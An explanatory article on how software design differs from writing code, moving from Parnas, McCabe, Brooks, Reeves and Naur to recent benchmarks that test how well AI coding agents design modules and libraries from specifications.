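# Software Design and Code Generation: Whether AI Can Design Software as Well as Write It

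## What software design is and how it differs from writing code

Software design is deciding how to divide a program into parts, what each part hides from the others and how the parts connect. Writing code is expressing those decisions, along with many smaller ones, in a language that a computer can execute. The two are easy to confuse because the same person often does both within the same hour, but they go wrong in different ways. A coding mistake tends to show up as a wrong answer or a crash, while a design mistake can go unnoticed for years, until somebody asks for a change that should take an afternoon and it takes a month.

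The difference matters more as coding agents spread. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands, repeating these steps until it judges the task done. Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* that agents increasingly build on code other agents wrote, and often rewrite existing code instead of reusing it. Producing a working program doesn't show that an agent can choose a structure that stays easy to change.

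### What "writing software" covers

Software development starts with deciding what to build, which produces a set of requirements. The IEEE Computer Society's *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, a survey of the accepted knowledge of software engineering, defines a requirement as a property that software must have to solve a real-world problem. One of its examples is that a bank account's balance shall never be negative. A specification gathers requirements into a statement of what the software must do, and it may leave the internal structure open. The rule about balances, for instance, does not specify whether one part of the program checks every withdrawal or each withdrawal screen runs its own check.

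Deciding where to put the check is design. A programmer who puts it in one place has created a module, a part of the program that people can understand and change largely on its own. The other parts use the module through its interface, which is what the module lets them see and use. Here the interface might be a single operation called "withdraw". The architecture consists of the design decisions that span the whole system and are hard to reverse, such as whether the bank keeps all its accounts in one database or spreads them over several.

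Implementation, the remaining activity, expresses the chosen structure in code. The programmer writes the statements, chooses loops and names, and fixes code that does not run. Most teams also write automated tests, which are small programs that run the software on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. A test for the bank might try to withdraw 50 from an account that holds 30 and check that the program rejects the withdrawal.

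In their 1975 paper *Programming-in-the-Large Versus Programming-in-the-Small*, Frank DeRemer and Hans Kron called composing a system out of parts "programming in the large" and writing the parts "programming in the small." They held that the two are essentially different activities and that the programming languages of the day supported only the second well.

The boundary between design and coding is blurry in practice, and Fred Brooks, Jack Reeves and Peter Naur each drew it in a different place. Engineers make many design decisions while they code. The choice of a sorting algorithm is usually a detail for the programmer, but it is architectural in a system that cannot meet its requirements without a particular algorithm. A decision can also be design to one group and a requirement to another. In an example from the *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, an architect chooses a "pipes-and-filters" structure,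 in which data flows through a chain of separate processing steps. This is a design decision to the customer but a requirement to the team that has to build one of the filters.

An AI system that wrote a program may not have designed it, because people may have made many of the design decisions beforehand. A model given a list of modules and their interfaces has mostly implementation left to do, whereas one given only a specification also has to design the program.

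### Parnas's index program

Two programs can behave alike and still differ in design. David Parnas (1972) gave the classic demonstration in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, where he divided one small program into modules in two ways.

The program builds a KWIC ("key word in context") index. It takes a list of lines, forms every circular shift of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. The line "clean water supply" yields two further shifts, "water supply clean" and "supply clean water", so a reader can find it under any of its three words. Parnas thought a good programmer could finish the job in a week or two, but he treated it as a large project because a truly large one would not have fitted in a paper.

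One way to divide the program is to draw a flowchart and turn each step into a module. An Input module reads the lines into memory, packs the characters four to a machine word (the computer's fixed-size unit of storage) and records where each line begins. A Circular Shift module then builds a table that lists each shift's original line and the memory address of its first character. An Alphabetizing module sorts the table alphabetically, and an Output module prints the index from the sorted table and the stored characters. A Master Control module runs the other four in sequence. Parnas believed that most programmers would propose roughly this division.

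His alternative, the information-hiding division, begins with a module called Line Storage, which holds the text and provides functions for other modules to use. One function returns the character at a given position in a given word of a given line. No other module accesses the memory where the text is stored. Input reads the lines and calls Line Storage to store them. A Circular Shifter provides corresponding functions for the shifts, so other modules can treat the shifts like ordinary stored lines, whether or not a stored copy exists. An Alphabetizer provides a function that returns the number of the shift at a given position in alphabetical order. Output and Master Control work much as before.

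Both divisions work. Parnas pointed out that the two programs might even be identical after assembly into machine code. The difference is in the forms of the program that people read, document and change.

To show that difference, Parnas listed five decisions a team might well want to change and asked which modules each change would affect.

| Likely change | Modules touched, flowchart division | Modules touched, information-hiding division |
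|---|---|---|
| Read a different input format | 1 (Input) | 1 (Input) |
| Stop keeping all the lines in memory at once | all 5 | 1 (Line Storage) |
| Stop packing characters four to a word | all 5 | 1 (Line Storage) |
| Store the shifts in full, or compute them on demand, instead of keeping a table of addresses | 3 (Circular Shift, Alphabetizing, Output) | 1 (Circular Shifter) |
| Sort bit by bit as needed, instead of once in advance | at least 2 (Alphabetizing, Output) | 1 (Alphabetizer) |

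Parnas gave no total, and he said of the last change only that it would be difficult in the flowchart division, because the printing code relies on a finished index. But if "every module" in the second and third rows is literal, the five revisions require at least 16 module edits under the flowchart division and 5 under the other. If a team had picked the flowchart division to save time, the extra edits would be its technical debt, meaning future work caused by an earlier design shortcut.

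The gap comes from coupling, the degree to which changing one module forces changes in others. In the flowchart division, all the modules read the same table formats directly, so the format of the stored text is in effect part of every interface. This coupling also makes the program harder to read, because a newcomer has to learn something about the three modules that run before Output to understand it. Parnas thought his alternative avoided this problem, though he called that judgment subjective.

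His remedy was information hiding. The designer lists the decisions that are hard to make or likely to change, then gives each one to a module that hides it from the rest of the program behind an interface that reveals as little as possible. The modules no longer match the steps in the processing, and nearly every step calls the Line Storage module.

Parnas also found a mistake in his own design. His interface for the Circular Shifter specified the order of the shifts, which no other module needed. This ruled out a version that produces the shifts in alphabetical order from the start, which would have left the Alphabetizer with almost nothing to do. He classed it as a design error, although the program ran correctly. He also thought the scheme would usually run slower, because many small functions mean many calls between modules, unless a tool inserted the functions' code directly wherever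 they were used.

The example is limited evidence because Parnas chose the five changes himself and had built one of the two designs around them. A revision that is not on his list, such as printing a page number beside each entry, would probably require changes to Input, Line Storage and Output even in the information-hiding division. No way of dividing a program makes every change easy. Designing a program therefore involves predicting which changes will come, and Parnas argues that programmers who start from a flowchart have not done this.

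### Cyclomatic complexity

Coupling is a relation between modules, but engineers also want to know how tangled the code is inside a single function, which is a named block of code that other code can call. The usual measure is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. Thomas McCabe proposed it in *A Complexity Measure* (1976) as a replacement for limits on length. At the time, IBM limited modules to 50 lines, and McCabe noted that a 50-line program of 25 consecutive IF statements could have as many as 33.5 million distinct paths, only a few of which anyone would ever test.

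Here is a function that sets the price of a museum ticket:

```
def ticket_price(age, is_member):
    price = 20
    if age < 12:
        price = 10
    if is_member:
        price = price - 2
    return price
```

The function contains two decision points, the two lines that begin with "if". Cyclomatic complexity is the number of decision points plus one, so this function scores 3. There are four possible routes through it (child or adult, member or not), but only three are independent, because the route for a child member recombines pieces of the other three.

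McCabe derived the rule from graph theory. In the graph, each node is a stretch of code that runs straight through, and each arrow is a possible step from one stretch to the next. The complexity is the number of arrows minus the number of nodes, plus two, which for the ticket function is 6 − 5 + 2 = 3. A condition that joins two tests with "and" counts as two decisions. Adding fifty lines of plain arithmetic would leave the complexity at 3, because they add no new paths.

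McCabe suggested a complexity limit of 10 per function, which he called "reasonable, but not magical". Programmers on his projects who exceeded it had to split or redo the function, except when it was a long list of simple cases. He had some evidence that more complex functions are less reliable. Members of a graphics project gave him 24 routines without first telling him that they had been troublesome. Their scores ran as high as 64, and the ranking by complexity closely matched the team's ranking by reliability.

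The limit applies to single functions, and adding up the scores for a whole program gives odd results. Suppose a programmer moves the member discount into its own function. The price function, which now has one decision, and the discount function each score 2, so the total rises from 3 to 4 although each piece is simpler. Martin Shepperd made this objection in 1988 in *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric*. Splitting up a program lowers the total only when it removes duplicated decisions.

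### Three ways of judging a design

Nearly every headline figure about AI and programming is a test result. Tests are good at finding wrong behavior, though a test suite can try only a finite number of the practically infinite possible cases. They show almost nothing about design, because a test runs the program, and the *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* lists modifiability among the qualities that nobody can observe while a program runs. Parnas's two index programs would pass exactly the same tests, though their designs differ.

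Test pass rates can miss large differences in design quality, as Orlanski and colleagues found with LibraryDesignBench, their benchmark for library design. One AI agent designs a library, which is a package of code for other programs to call, and three other agents then write programs with it. Those programs passed between 84.1% and 86.6% of their tests whichever agent designed the library, and 86.4% when there was no library. But the benchmark's full score, which also counts how simple the programs are, was 48.9 out of 100 for the best designer, Claude Opus 5.5, and 31.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

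Tests can also distort the measurement of design ability. If a test calls particular internal functions by name, the program must include those functions, so the test's author has already done part of the design. Researchers who want to see an AI system design for itself therefore have to test only the program's external behavior. They judge its internal structure by static measures, human review or the effort later needed to work with the code.

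Static measures are numbers that a tool computes from the text of the code without running it. Some measure cyclomatic complexity, while others count duplicated lines or search for code smells, which are structures that work but suggest a design problem. Static measures take little effort to compute, give the same answer every time, and allow comparisons across thousands of programs. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) uses cyclomatic complexity and McCabe's threshold of 10 as the starting point for structural erosion, a measure of how concentrated complexity is in AI-written code.

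These measures record the symptoms of a design but not its purpose. A count of branches does not show how many modules depend on a storage format, so it could be the same for both of Parnas's divisions. Even as a measure of complexity, the count may be less informative than it seems. Shepperd reviewed the studies available in 1988 and found that their clearest result was a strong correlation between cyclomatic complexity and the length of the code. In a considerable number of them, counting lines predicted errors or effort better. A high score is a reason to inspect the function, but it does not establish that the design is bad.

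An experienced person who reads the code can consider what the project is for, which changes are coming, and whether a new module duplicates an old one. Teams have long held design reviews for this reason, and open-source projects rely on maintainers, who accept or reject changes. But review is slow, and reviewers disagree with one another and with past decisions. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, had maintainers judge proposed fixes for SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects. The fixes included the human-written reference solutions, which the projects had once accepted, but the maintainers would have merged only 68% of those solutions. METR therefore reports AI results as a share of that 68%, so that AI is not penalized for rejections that human work receives too. Review also measures what people like to read, and it is an open question whether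 coding agents find the same code easy to work with.

The most direct way to judge a design is to have somebody use or change the code and record how much work it takes, which turns Parnas's thought experiment into a real one. In SlopCodeBench, an agent writes a program, then repeatedly extends its own code to meet new specifications. One task is a tool for searching source code. The first version handles only Python files. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, the third requires searching by the structure of the code instead of its text, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that wires Python into every part of the first version passes the first round of tests but faces rewrites at the second and fifth stages, which it could have avoided by hiding the choice of language behind one interface. LibraryDesignBench applies the same idea to using code instead of changing it.

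Measuring how easily a design can be changed later takes a lot of work, since each design needs another full round of development before anyone can grade it. The result also depends on which changes the experimenter picks, as it did for Parnas, and on the skill of whoever makes them. When Orlanski and colleagues gave their agents mature libraries written by people, the programs reached only 61.5 out of 100 for simplicity, measured against expert solutions that used the same libraries. Much of that shortfall comes from the agents, so a fair test of design compares different libraries used by the same agents.

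## Whether code can be generated from a complete design

Once a team has chosen its modules, what each one hides and how they connect, the remaining coding is clerical work if the team's documents record every decision that matters. Fred Brooks, Jack Reeves and Peter Naur all thought, decades before language models, that the documents do not record them all, though for different reasons.

### Brooks: deciding is harder than writing down

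Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, divided the work of building software into essential and accidental tasks. The essential task is to design the conceptual structure, which consists of the data, the relationships among data items, the algorithms and the calls between functions. The accidental task is to represent that structure in a programming language and make it run within the machine's limits of speed and memory. He believed the essential task was the hard one, and that syntax errors were "fuzz" compared with the conceptual errors in most systems.

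If a fraction f of the work is accidental, a tool that removes all of it multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − f), so a tenfold gain needs f = 0.9. Brooks argued that object-oriented programming, which spares designers much syntactic detail, could bring a tenfold gain only if that detail made up nine-tenths of the work of designing a program, and he doubted that it did. The argument depends on the size of f, which he estimated from experience and did not measure. He also credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain, which by the same formula means that at least four-fifths of the work before them was accidental.

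Brooks was no more hopeful about "automatic programming", the generation of a program from a statement of the problem. He quoted Parnas, who called the phrase a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than the ones then available, and held that the specification usually has to give the method of solution, not just the problem. Brooks allowed exceptions for generators of sorting programs and some systems for integrating differential equations, which work well because they can pick from a library of known methods. He could not see how to extend this to ordinary software. He also thought that clients do not know what they want in enough detail, and that nobody can specify a modern product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it.

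The best reply to Brooks is that his ceiling applies only to tools that express decisions somebody else has made. A coding agent that receives a one-page request also chooses the data structures and modules, so it does part of the essential task, well or badly, and the formula no longer limits it. His point about clients is harder to answer, because an agent cannot find out what clients want before they have decided. But it can build a version in an hour for them to try, and Brooks recommended rapid prototyping for this purpose.

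### Reeves: the source code is the design

In *What Is Software Design?*, Reeves (1992) described a finished engineering design as a set of documents from which a separate manufacturing team can build the product without further help from the designers. He concluded that source code is the only software document that meets this standard. Compilers and linkers do the manufacturing by turning source code into a runnable program, at almost no cost. He considered diagrams and module plans useful aids, but not the design.

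He pointed to several facts that this view explains. Programmers revise or rewrite even small pieces of code during testing, and no factory would tolerate that much rework, though it is normal while engineers refine a design. Design documents are also more accurate when programmers write them after the code, because testing has refined only the version of the design in the code. On one of his own projects, the team learned late, and only by building and testing the system, that it had hidden the wrong design decision. Something inside module A had to happen in a particular order with module B, but A's interface hid its internals and left no way to call B at the right moment. The team patched A repeatedly until each new fix was likely to break an older one, and Reeves and his colleagues had to volunteer unpaid overtime before management would let them change the design.

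On this view, code can be generated from a complete design, as compilers routinely do, but a complete design is already source code.

Reeves acknowledged that he was assuming his premise and might not be able to prove it. On *The Source Code Is The Design*, a wiki page where programmers argued about the essay, Walden Mathews objected that development produces a chain of loosely connected artifacts and that it seems wrong to call any one of them the design. Reeves's own position allows for some of this, since he wanted extra documents to record knowledge about the problem that never reaches the code. Thirteen years after the essay, Reeves (2005) wrote that he had expected an industry expert to rebut it and that he had not changed his mind.

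### The reply from compilers

The strongest reply to both men also comes from compilers. They generate code from higher-level descriptions, and the level has kept rising. Programmers once chose which machine register would hold each number, but compilers now do this. Packing characters four to a word was a design decision for Parnas, but the text types built into most languages now settle it. A database query specifies which records to fetch and leaves the method of finding them to the database. By Reeves's test, the design is whatever text a tool can build from unaided. If an agent can build a program from a page of English, perhaps the page is now the design and the code is the manufactured product.

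But the definition of a programming language fixes, with some exceptions, what each valid program does, so a compiler may choose only among versions that behave the same way. A design written in English fixes the behavior only in the cases its writer thought of. Two agents could follow it faithfully and still produce programs that behave differently in other cases.

The second difference matters more for design. People and agents edit the code that agents write, so its structure affects their later work, whereas almost nobody edits a compiler's output. Structure would matter less if teams threw the generated code away and regenerated it whenever the specification changed, as some now propose.

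### Naur: part of the design stays in people's heads

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) described a compiler that group A had written and group B wanted to adapt to a slightly larger language and a different computer. A gave B the annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice, and reviewed B's proposals for adding the new features. In several major cases, B had overlooked facilities that the documents discussed at length and had instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the original structure. A saw this instantly and proposed simple solutions within the structure. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's guidance. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but formless additions had made it ineffective.

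Naur explained this with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's notion of "theory". A person who has a theory of something can do it, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can explain how each part relates to the world outside, justify why it is the way it is, and respond well to a request for change. Naur's argument depends mostly on the last ability. To fit a new feature into a program, a programmer has to see which existing feature it resembles. Naur held that nobody can reduce this kind of similarity to rules, any more than the similarity between faces or tunes, so no document can fully contain the theory. This would explain how a program can decay even though every change to it works. Naur wrote that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it keeps running, and that a new team can revive it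 only by rebuilding the theory.

The evidence is thin. Naur described two cases, the compiler and a large system for monitoring factories, from his own experience or that of people he knew. The compiler case shows that one capable group failed to get the theory out of one set of documents, but it doesn't show that no documents could convey it. Balbir Barn and Tony Clark, writing from a software modeling perspective, objected that people must be able to state a theory independently of the program, because otherwise they can test it only after the program exists, which is too late.

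*Knowledge as Code* (2026) makes the opposite claim to Naur's. It argues that coding agents remember nothing between sessions, so the theory has to be kept outside them, mainly in the code, where people can inspect and run it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) describes a programming environment based on the view that well-composed natural language is a very effective way to convey a program's theory. But agents' lack of memory shows only that they need a written theory, not that a written theory is enough. A better reply to Naur may be that language models learn similarity from examples and do not need it stated as rules. They would still lack what the builders knew about the particular program and its users but never wrote down.

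### Generating programs from models and from specifications

Attempts to skip the coding step are older than language models. In the 1980s and 1990s, vendors sold CASE (computer-aided software engineering) tools, which let developers draw a system as diagrams and in some cases generated code from them. Brooks thought graphical programming would come to nothing, because software has no natural shape in space and each diagram shows only one aspect of it. He added that programmers draw flowcharts after writing the program. Reeves called CASE tools popular but not universal. Model-driven engineering had the same aim, and it treats models as the main product and derives the code from them automatically. Program synthesis searches for a program that provably meets a formal specification. In one version, called sketching, a programmer writes a partial program and a constraint solver fills in the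 low-level details. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) reviews this history and reports that synthesis could guarantee correctness but struggled with large programs and with the range of things people could express. Language models are strong in both areas but don't guarantee correctness.

The current successor is specification-driven development, in which a team writes a structured specification and a coding agent produces the code. Alenezi describes a workflow of specifying, planning, implementing and validating, with automated checks between the steps, and names GitHub's Spec Kit as one toolkit that supports it. Teams practice it at three levels of strictness. In "spec-first" work the specification guides the first version, in "spec-anchored" work the team keeps it up to date alongside the code, and in "spec-as-source"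 work people edit only the specification and regenerate the code from it. These specifications can include architecture as well as behavior, so teams still design the software, but they do some of that work in a document that people can review before any code exists.

The strictest level is possible at a small scale. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) had a language model write a 926-word specification for a coding agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built the program from it, and the new program then built another version of itself from the same specification. The specification covers the command-line interface, the required behavior and the loop in which the agent calls tools and reads the results. Because it is so short, the agent that builds the program decides most of the internal structure. The subject also helped, since language models have seen many descriptions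 of coding agents.

### Rebuilding libraries from recovered documents

One way to test this is to give agents more or less of a design and compare the programs they write. *The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) did this with existing software. Language models first reconstructed a project's design documents from a map of the dependencies between its files and from files such as the README. These documents were a plain statement of what the stakeholders want, a list of requirements, and a description of the architecture.

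A coding agent then rebuilt 29 small Python libraries from scratch. Of the design documents, it received only the statement of intent in one condition, which resembles the prompt a developer might write. In the other, it also received the requirements and the architecture. Both conditions included 30% of the tests and a list of the modules, classes and functions that the tests would call. The researchers kept the other 70% of the tests for grading. The agent ran on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and attempted each library three times for each condition and each of two models that wrote the documents.

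The extra documents barely changed whether the code worked. The agent passed 33.7% of the hidden tests with the intent alone and 35.8% with all the documents, a difference that could be due to chance. It ran out of its 1,000 allowed steps in 69% of runs, which may have limited the scores in both conditions.

The full documents did change the structure of the code. Sas and colleagues measured this by counting only the modules that the supplied list did not already reveal. Precision (P) is the share of the agent's modules that the original also has, recall (R) is the share of the original's modules that the agent re-created, and F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R). If the original has four such modules and the agent creates five, three of them matching, then precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. On the 24 libraries where the measure applies, the full documents raised average F1 from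 0.54 to 0.63. Most of the gain came from recall, so the agent re-created modules that it would otherwise have left out. The grouping of functions and classes into modules was already close to the original without the documents, and did not improve with them.

So a design document can steer how an agent divides a program, and tests alone would have missed this effect. But resembling the original doesn't show that a design is good, because the original is one of many valid designs. Nobody in the experiment tried changing the rebuilt libraries to see how easy they were to modify.

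Sas and colleagues had another model, GPT-6 Luna, grade the documents for 1,000 projects from 1 to 5. For all three models that wrote them, the statement of intent scored highest (3.10 to 3.77) and the architecture document lowest (2.67 to 3.30). Among the requirements, the functional ones, which state what the software does, scored 2.88 to 3.75. The non-functional ones, which cover qualities such as speed, security and reliability, scored only 1.77 to 2.52. Dependency maps and build files rarely mention performance or security targets, so the models had little to recover. This weakly supports Naur, because the reasons behind a program were the hardest part to recover from its files. However, the models might have found more in the full source code, which they did not read.

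### Code skeletons, class diagrams and bare requirements

He, Chen and Cao (2026), in *From What to How*, studied this question using designs that people had written. Their benchmark, DesBench, contains 30 small Java projects, including ones for a cinema, a library and an airline, with a total of 194 classes and 737 tests. Every model received a description of the domain and the functional requirements. In some settings it also received method names, a class diagram (a drawing of the classes, their operations and their relationships) or a code skeleton, in which the classes and methods exist but the bodies of the main methods are empty.

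The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of five attempts passes all of a project's tests, for three of the seven models.

| Added to the requirements | DeepSeek-R1 671B | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Method names | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Class diagram | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Code skeleton | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Class diagram and code skeleton | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

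The zeros are weak evidence that these models could not design, because they mostly result from tests that call the reference solution's classes and methods by name. Given only the requirements, DeepSeek-R1 reproduced 67% of the class names and 37% of the method names, so even a working program would have failed if it used different names. Even with the class diagram, a single mismatched name caused a failure when the model wrote a method called calculateTotalArtworkPrice instead of calculateTotalPrice.

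Other errors were about design. In a system for reviewing papers, the class diagram gave each user a list of roles, so one person could be both an author and a reviewer. The smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 instead made authors and reviewers separate kinds of user, so no one could be both. In another project, DeepSeek-R1 linked two relationships that the diagram kept separate, so the program counted one application for 5,500 twice and reported a total of 11,000.

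He and colleagues also asked the models to draw the class diagrams, then compared them with the reference diagrams, allowing for synonyms. Given both the description and the requirements, DeepSeek-R1 scored an F1 of 0.85 for classes, 0.83 for inheritance (which class is a special kind of which), 0.72 for other relationships between classes, 0.70 for attributes and 0.56 for operations. Every model matched operations less well than classes. This may reflect a weakness in design, since deciding which class should do what is a core part of it. But operations are also where two competent designers would differ most, and the scoring counts any difference from the reference as an error.

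The seven models date from November 2023 to January 2025, and newer ones are far more capable. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoided the naming problem by giving agents an interface contract, which fixes the names, arguments and return types that the tests use and leaves the architecture to the agent. The agent starts from an empty folder and must pass every hidden test to complete a project. GPT-6 Astra, in OpenAI's Codex tool, completed 15 of 17 projects, and in the other two it passed 505 of 507 tests and 308 of 320. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 14 in its better run. Eleven of the 17 come from well-known projects that the models had very likely seen in training, so unfamiliar software would probably be harder. The results show that strong agents can usually get from a detailed specification to working code without being given a design, though nobody graded the structure of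 that code.

### Revising the design before coding

Reeves thought that a plan nobody revises is likely to be wrong. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this claim in *Repo0*. Their system, which has the same name, breaks the requirements into small pieces, records which belong together, and assigns them to components. It then reshapes the components until two measures settle.

One measure is cohesion, the share of possible pairs of requirements within a component that are actually linked. A component that serves four requirements has six possible pairs. If only three are linked, its cohesion is 0.5. This is below the threshold of 2/3, so the system splits the component if it is also large enough. The other measure, which the paper calls coupling, is the overlap between the requirements that two components serve. If A serves five requirements and B serves four of the same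 five, the overlap is 4/5. This is above the threshold of 0.7, so a language model decides whether to merge them. The system writes code only when no splits or merges remain, and it tests each component as it goes.

With GPT-5 mini, Repo0 passed 74.4% of the tests on a project modeled on Django, a large web framework, compared with 47.3% for a rival system that draws up one plan and doesn't change it. When Chen and colleagues ran Repo0 without the revisions, its pass rate fell by 8.5, 12.0 and 13.3 percentage points on three projects. On the second project, a statistics library, another comparison in the same paper found a loss of only 3.6 points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. When the model could restructure freely on that library, without the two measures, it did worse than Repo0, and its results fell after the first round.

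This supports revising a plan, but it tests only half of what Reeves believed. Repo0 fixes the boundaries between components before it writes any code, and after that it can only reword their descriptions. Comparing requirements would not have revealed the timing problem in Reeves's module A, which appeared only when the system ran.

### What a design document leaves open

The smallest decisions a design leaves open are matters of convention. For example, a class diagram in DesBench lists the courses in an academic program but leaves the programmer to infer that other code will need a method for reading the list. Some of the older models did not supply it. Larger open decisions include the algorithms and data structures inside each module, and any modules that the document does not name. Design documents also often omit targets for speed and security, as well as any guess about which changes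 will come later, which Parnas thought should determine how to divide the program.

The compiler fills the machine-level gaps, and the person who writes the tests or the interface contract chooses the names and types that other code can see. The coding agent makes nearly all the other choices while it generates the code, and people make them only if the agent asks or if they read the result and object. The agent may choose differently each time a team regenerates the program from its specification.

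A specification may require only that a bank balance never be negative. If an account holds 30 and two requests to withdraw 20 arrive at the same moment, a program that checks both before subtracting either will approve both, and the balance will drop to −10. Somebody has to decide whether the second request waits, fails or tries again, and which module enforces the answer. Since the specification leaves this open, the agent that writes the withdrawal code either makes these decisions or overlooks them.

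## How well AI designs software from an open specification

LibraryDesignBench (Orlanski and colleagues, September 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether an agent can choose modules and interfaces for itself. It grades a library only by the programs that other agents write with it.

### Designing a library for other agents

The benchmark has 15 design tasks, six in Python, five in Rust, three in Haskell and one in TypeScript. In one Rust task, the agent has to write a library for building command-line tools. The specification lists capabilities such as subcommands, typed values, rules about which options may appear together, and generated help text, but it does not name any function or type. The agent also sees two or three sample problems that the library should make easy, and learns that the library's main users will be coding agents and that senior engineers will review the work.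 It has four hours and cannot use the internet or an existing library that does the same job.

Three weaker agents, GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM 5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then write programs with the result. They work on 242 problems across the 15 tasks. One of the problems for the command-line library is a tool called site-plan, which has to accept the same option in four spellings (`-n docs`, `-ndocs`, `-n=docs` and `--site-name=docs`) and require exactly one option from a certain group. A good library lets the program declare these rules in a few lines instead of parsing the typed text itself. The agents are instructed to keep their own code thin and rely on the library.

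Each designer builds every library three times, so its result is based on 2,178 programs. For comparison, the same three agents also solve the problems with no library and with a mature human-written one, such as pandas for tables of data or clap for command-line tools.

The score of one program is q² × s, where q is the share of tests it passes and s is its simplicity. To get s, Orlanski and colleagues compare the program with a reference solution that experts wrote using the human-written library. They take four measures of each:

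- lines of code
- cyclomatic complexity
- cognitive complexity, which charges more for a branch inside another branch
- Halstead volume, which grows with the number of operators, names and values and with how many different ones there are

The score is the average of four ratios, one for each measure. Each ratio is the reference's number divided by the program's number, capped at 1, so a program gets no extra credit for being smaller than the reference.

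A program that passes 90% of its tests and is twice the reference's size on every measure has a q² of 0.81 and an s of 0.5, so it scores 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405, or 40.5 on the published scale of 0 to 100. Squaring q makes correctness count for more. A program that passes 80% of its tests at the reference's size scores 0.64, slightly less than the 0.67 for a fully correct program 1.5 times the reference's size. The benchmark score averages the programs within each task, then weights all 15 tasks equally.

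### Results

The table gives the results for eight of the eleven designer setups and for the two comparison conditions.

| Source of the library | Score | Tests passed | Simplicity | Cost to build one library | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 86.6% | 64.5 | $9.62 | $0.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.5 | 86.1% | 62.7 | $14.81 | $0.20 |
| Human-written library | 46.6 | 85.4% | 61.5 | – | $0.24 |
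| GPT-6 Astra | 45.1 | 85.7% | 58.7 | $3.63 | $0.16 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.0 | 86.0% | 58.6 | $8.70 | $0.18 |
| GLM 5.3 | 41.8 | 84.1% | 57.1 | $21.06 | $0.23 |
| Grok 4.6 | 39.7 | 84.6% | 54.1 | $2.63 | $0.23 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 38.5 | 85.2% | 51.6 | $0.30 | $0.15 |
| No library | 34.4 | 86.4% | 46.3 | – | $0.10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.2 | 84.9% | 42.0 | $0.31 | $0.18 |

Because the pass rates are so close, nearly all the differences in score come from simplicity. A simplicity of 64.5 corresponds to programs roughly one and a half times the size of the reference, and 46.3 to programs more than twice its size. The agents wrote more code with DeepSeek V4 Pro's libraries than with no library.

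Two designers scored higher than the human-written libraries, with Claude Opus 5.5 ahead by 2.3 points. That lead is larger than the variation Orlanski and colleagues estimated between repeated runs, but their estimate covers only reruns of these 15 tasks, and a different set of tasks could shift or reverse a gap of that size. All three user agents ranked the same three designers highest (Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) and DeepSeek V4 Pro last, and none favored a designer from its own model family.

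The agents also spent more per program with the human-written library (24 cents) than without a library (about ten cents), because they had to read it first. The extra cost may not be worthwhile for a program that nobody will change again. The benchmark measures the benefit as less code to maintain, but nobody in the experiment maintained the code afterward.

How well a model designs can also depend on the software that runs it. Most of the designer models ran in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately plain agent program. Fable 5.1 scored 47.5 there but 39.9 in Claude Code, a drop of 7.6 points, which is bigger than the gap between Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3. Orlanski and colleagues don't explain the drop. A table like this one therefore ranks combinations of model and tool, and a team using a different tool might see a different order.

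Agent-written libraries did worst in Haskell. In about 70% of the 33 pairings of eleven designer setups with three Haskell tasks, agents scored lower with the agent-written library than with no library. On three of the 15 tasks, agents also did better without a library than with the human-written one, and on those tasks they scored 3.2 points lower with Opus 5.5's libraries than with none.

### What made the programs longer than necessary

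To find out where the extra code came from, Orlanski and colleagues sampled 810 programs that passed some tests, failed others and were larger than the reference. An AI auditor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read each program along with the library and named the main reason for the program's size. In 64% of cases, the library had roughly the right capability, but its interface was too rigid or took too much code to use. The library lacked the capability in only 14%. In another 18%, the user agent missed a shorter solution. Bugs in the library accounted for most of the rest.

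The most common cause, with 215 of the 810 cases, was a fixed policy, meaning that the library did the job in one way and offered no setting to change it. For example, if a table library always sorts capital letters before lowercase ones, a program that needs ordinary alphabetical order has to sort the rows itself, even though the library contains a sorting function. Parnas advised hiding the decisions that are likely to change, but a library of this kind hides a decision that its users need to make. The second most common cause, with 162 cases, was a routine sequence of steps that every program had to write out because the library had no single call for it.

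Agents also tended to build only what the specification named, although their instructions asked for everything that users would reasonably expect. Command-line tools often let people shorten an option, so that `--verb` works for `--verbose`. Of the 33 command-line libraries that agents wrote, 24 had no easy way to support shortened options, and those libraries scored 16.7 points lower than the rest on problems that needed them. The agents failed to foresee how people would use the software, and Parnas's five likely changes call for the same kind of foresight.

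The auditor, however, concluded that the existing library could have produced the right answer in 43% of the failed tests from the same 810 programs. Most often, the agent had found the right function but missed a fact it needed to call it correctly, such as a default value or a condition that had to hold first. An agent that learns a library by reading it needs the documentation to include such facts.

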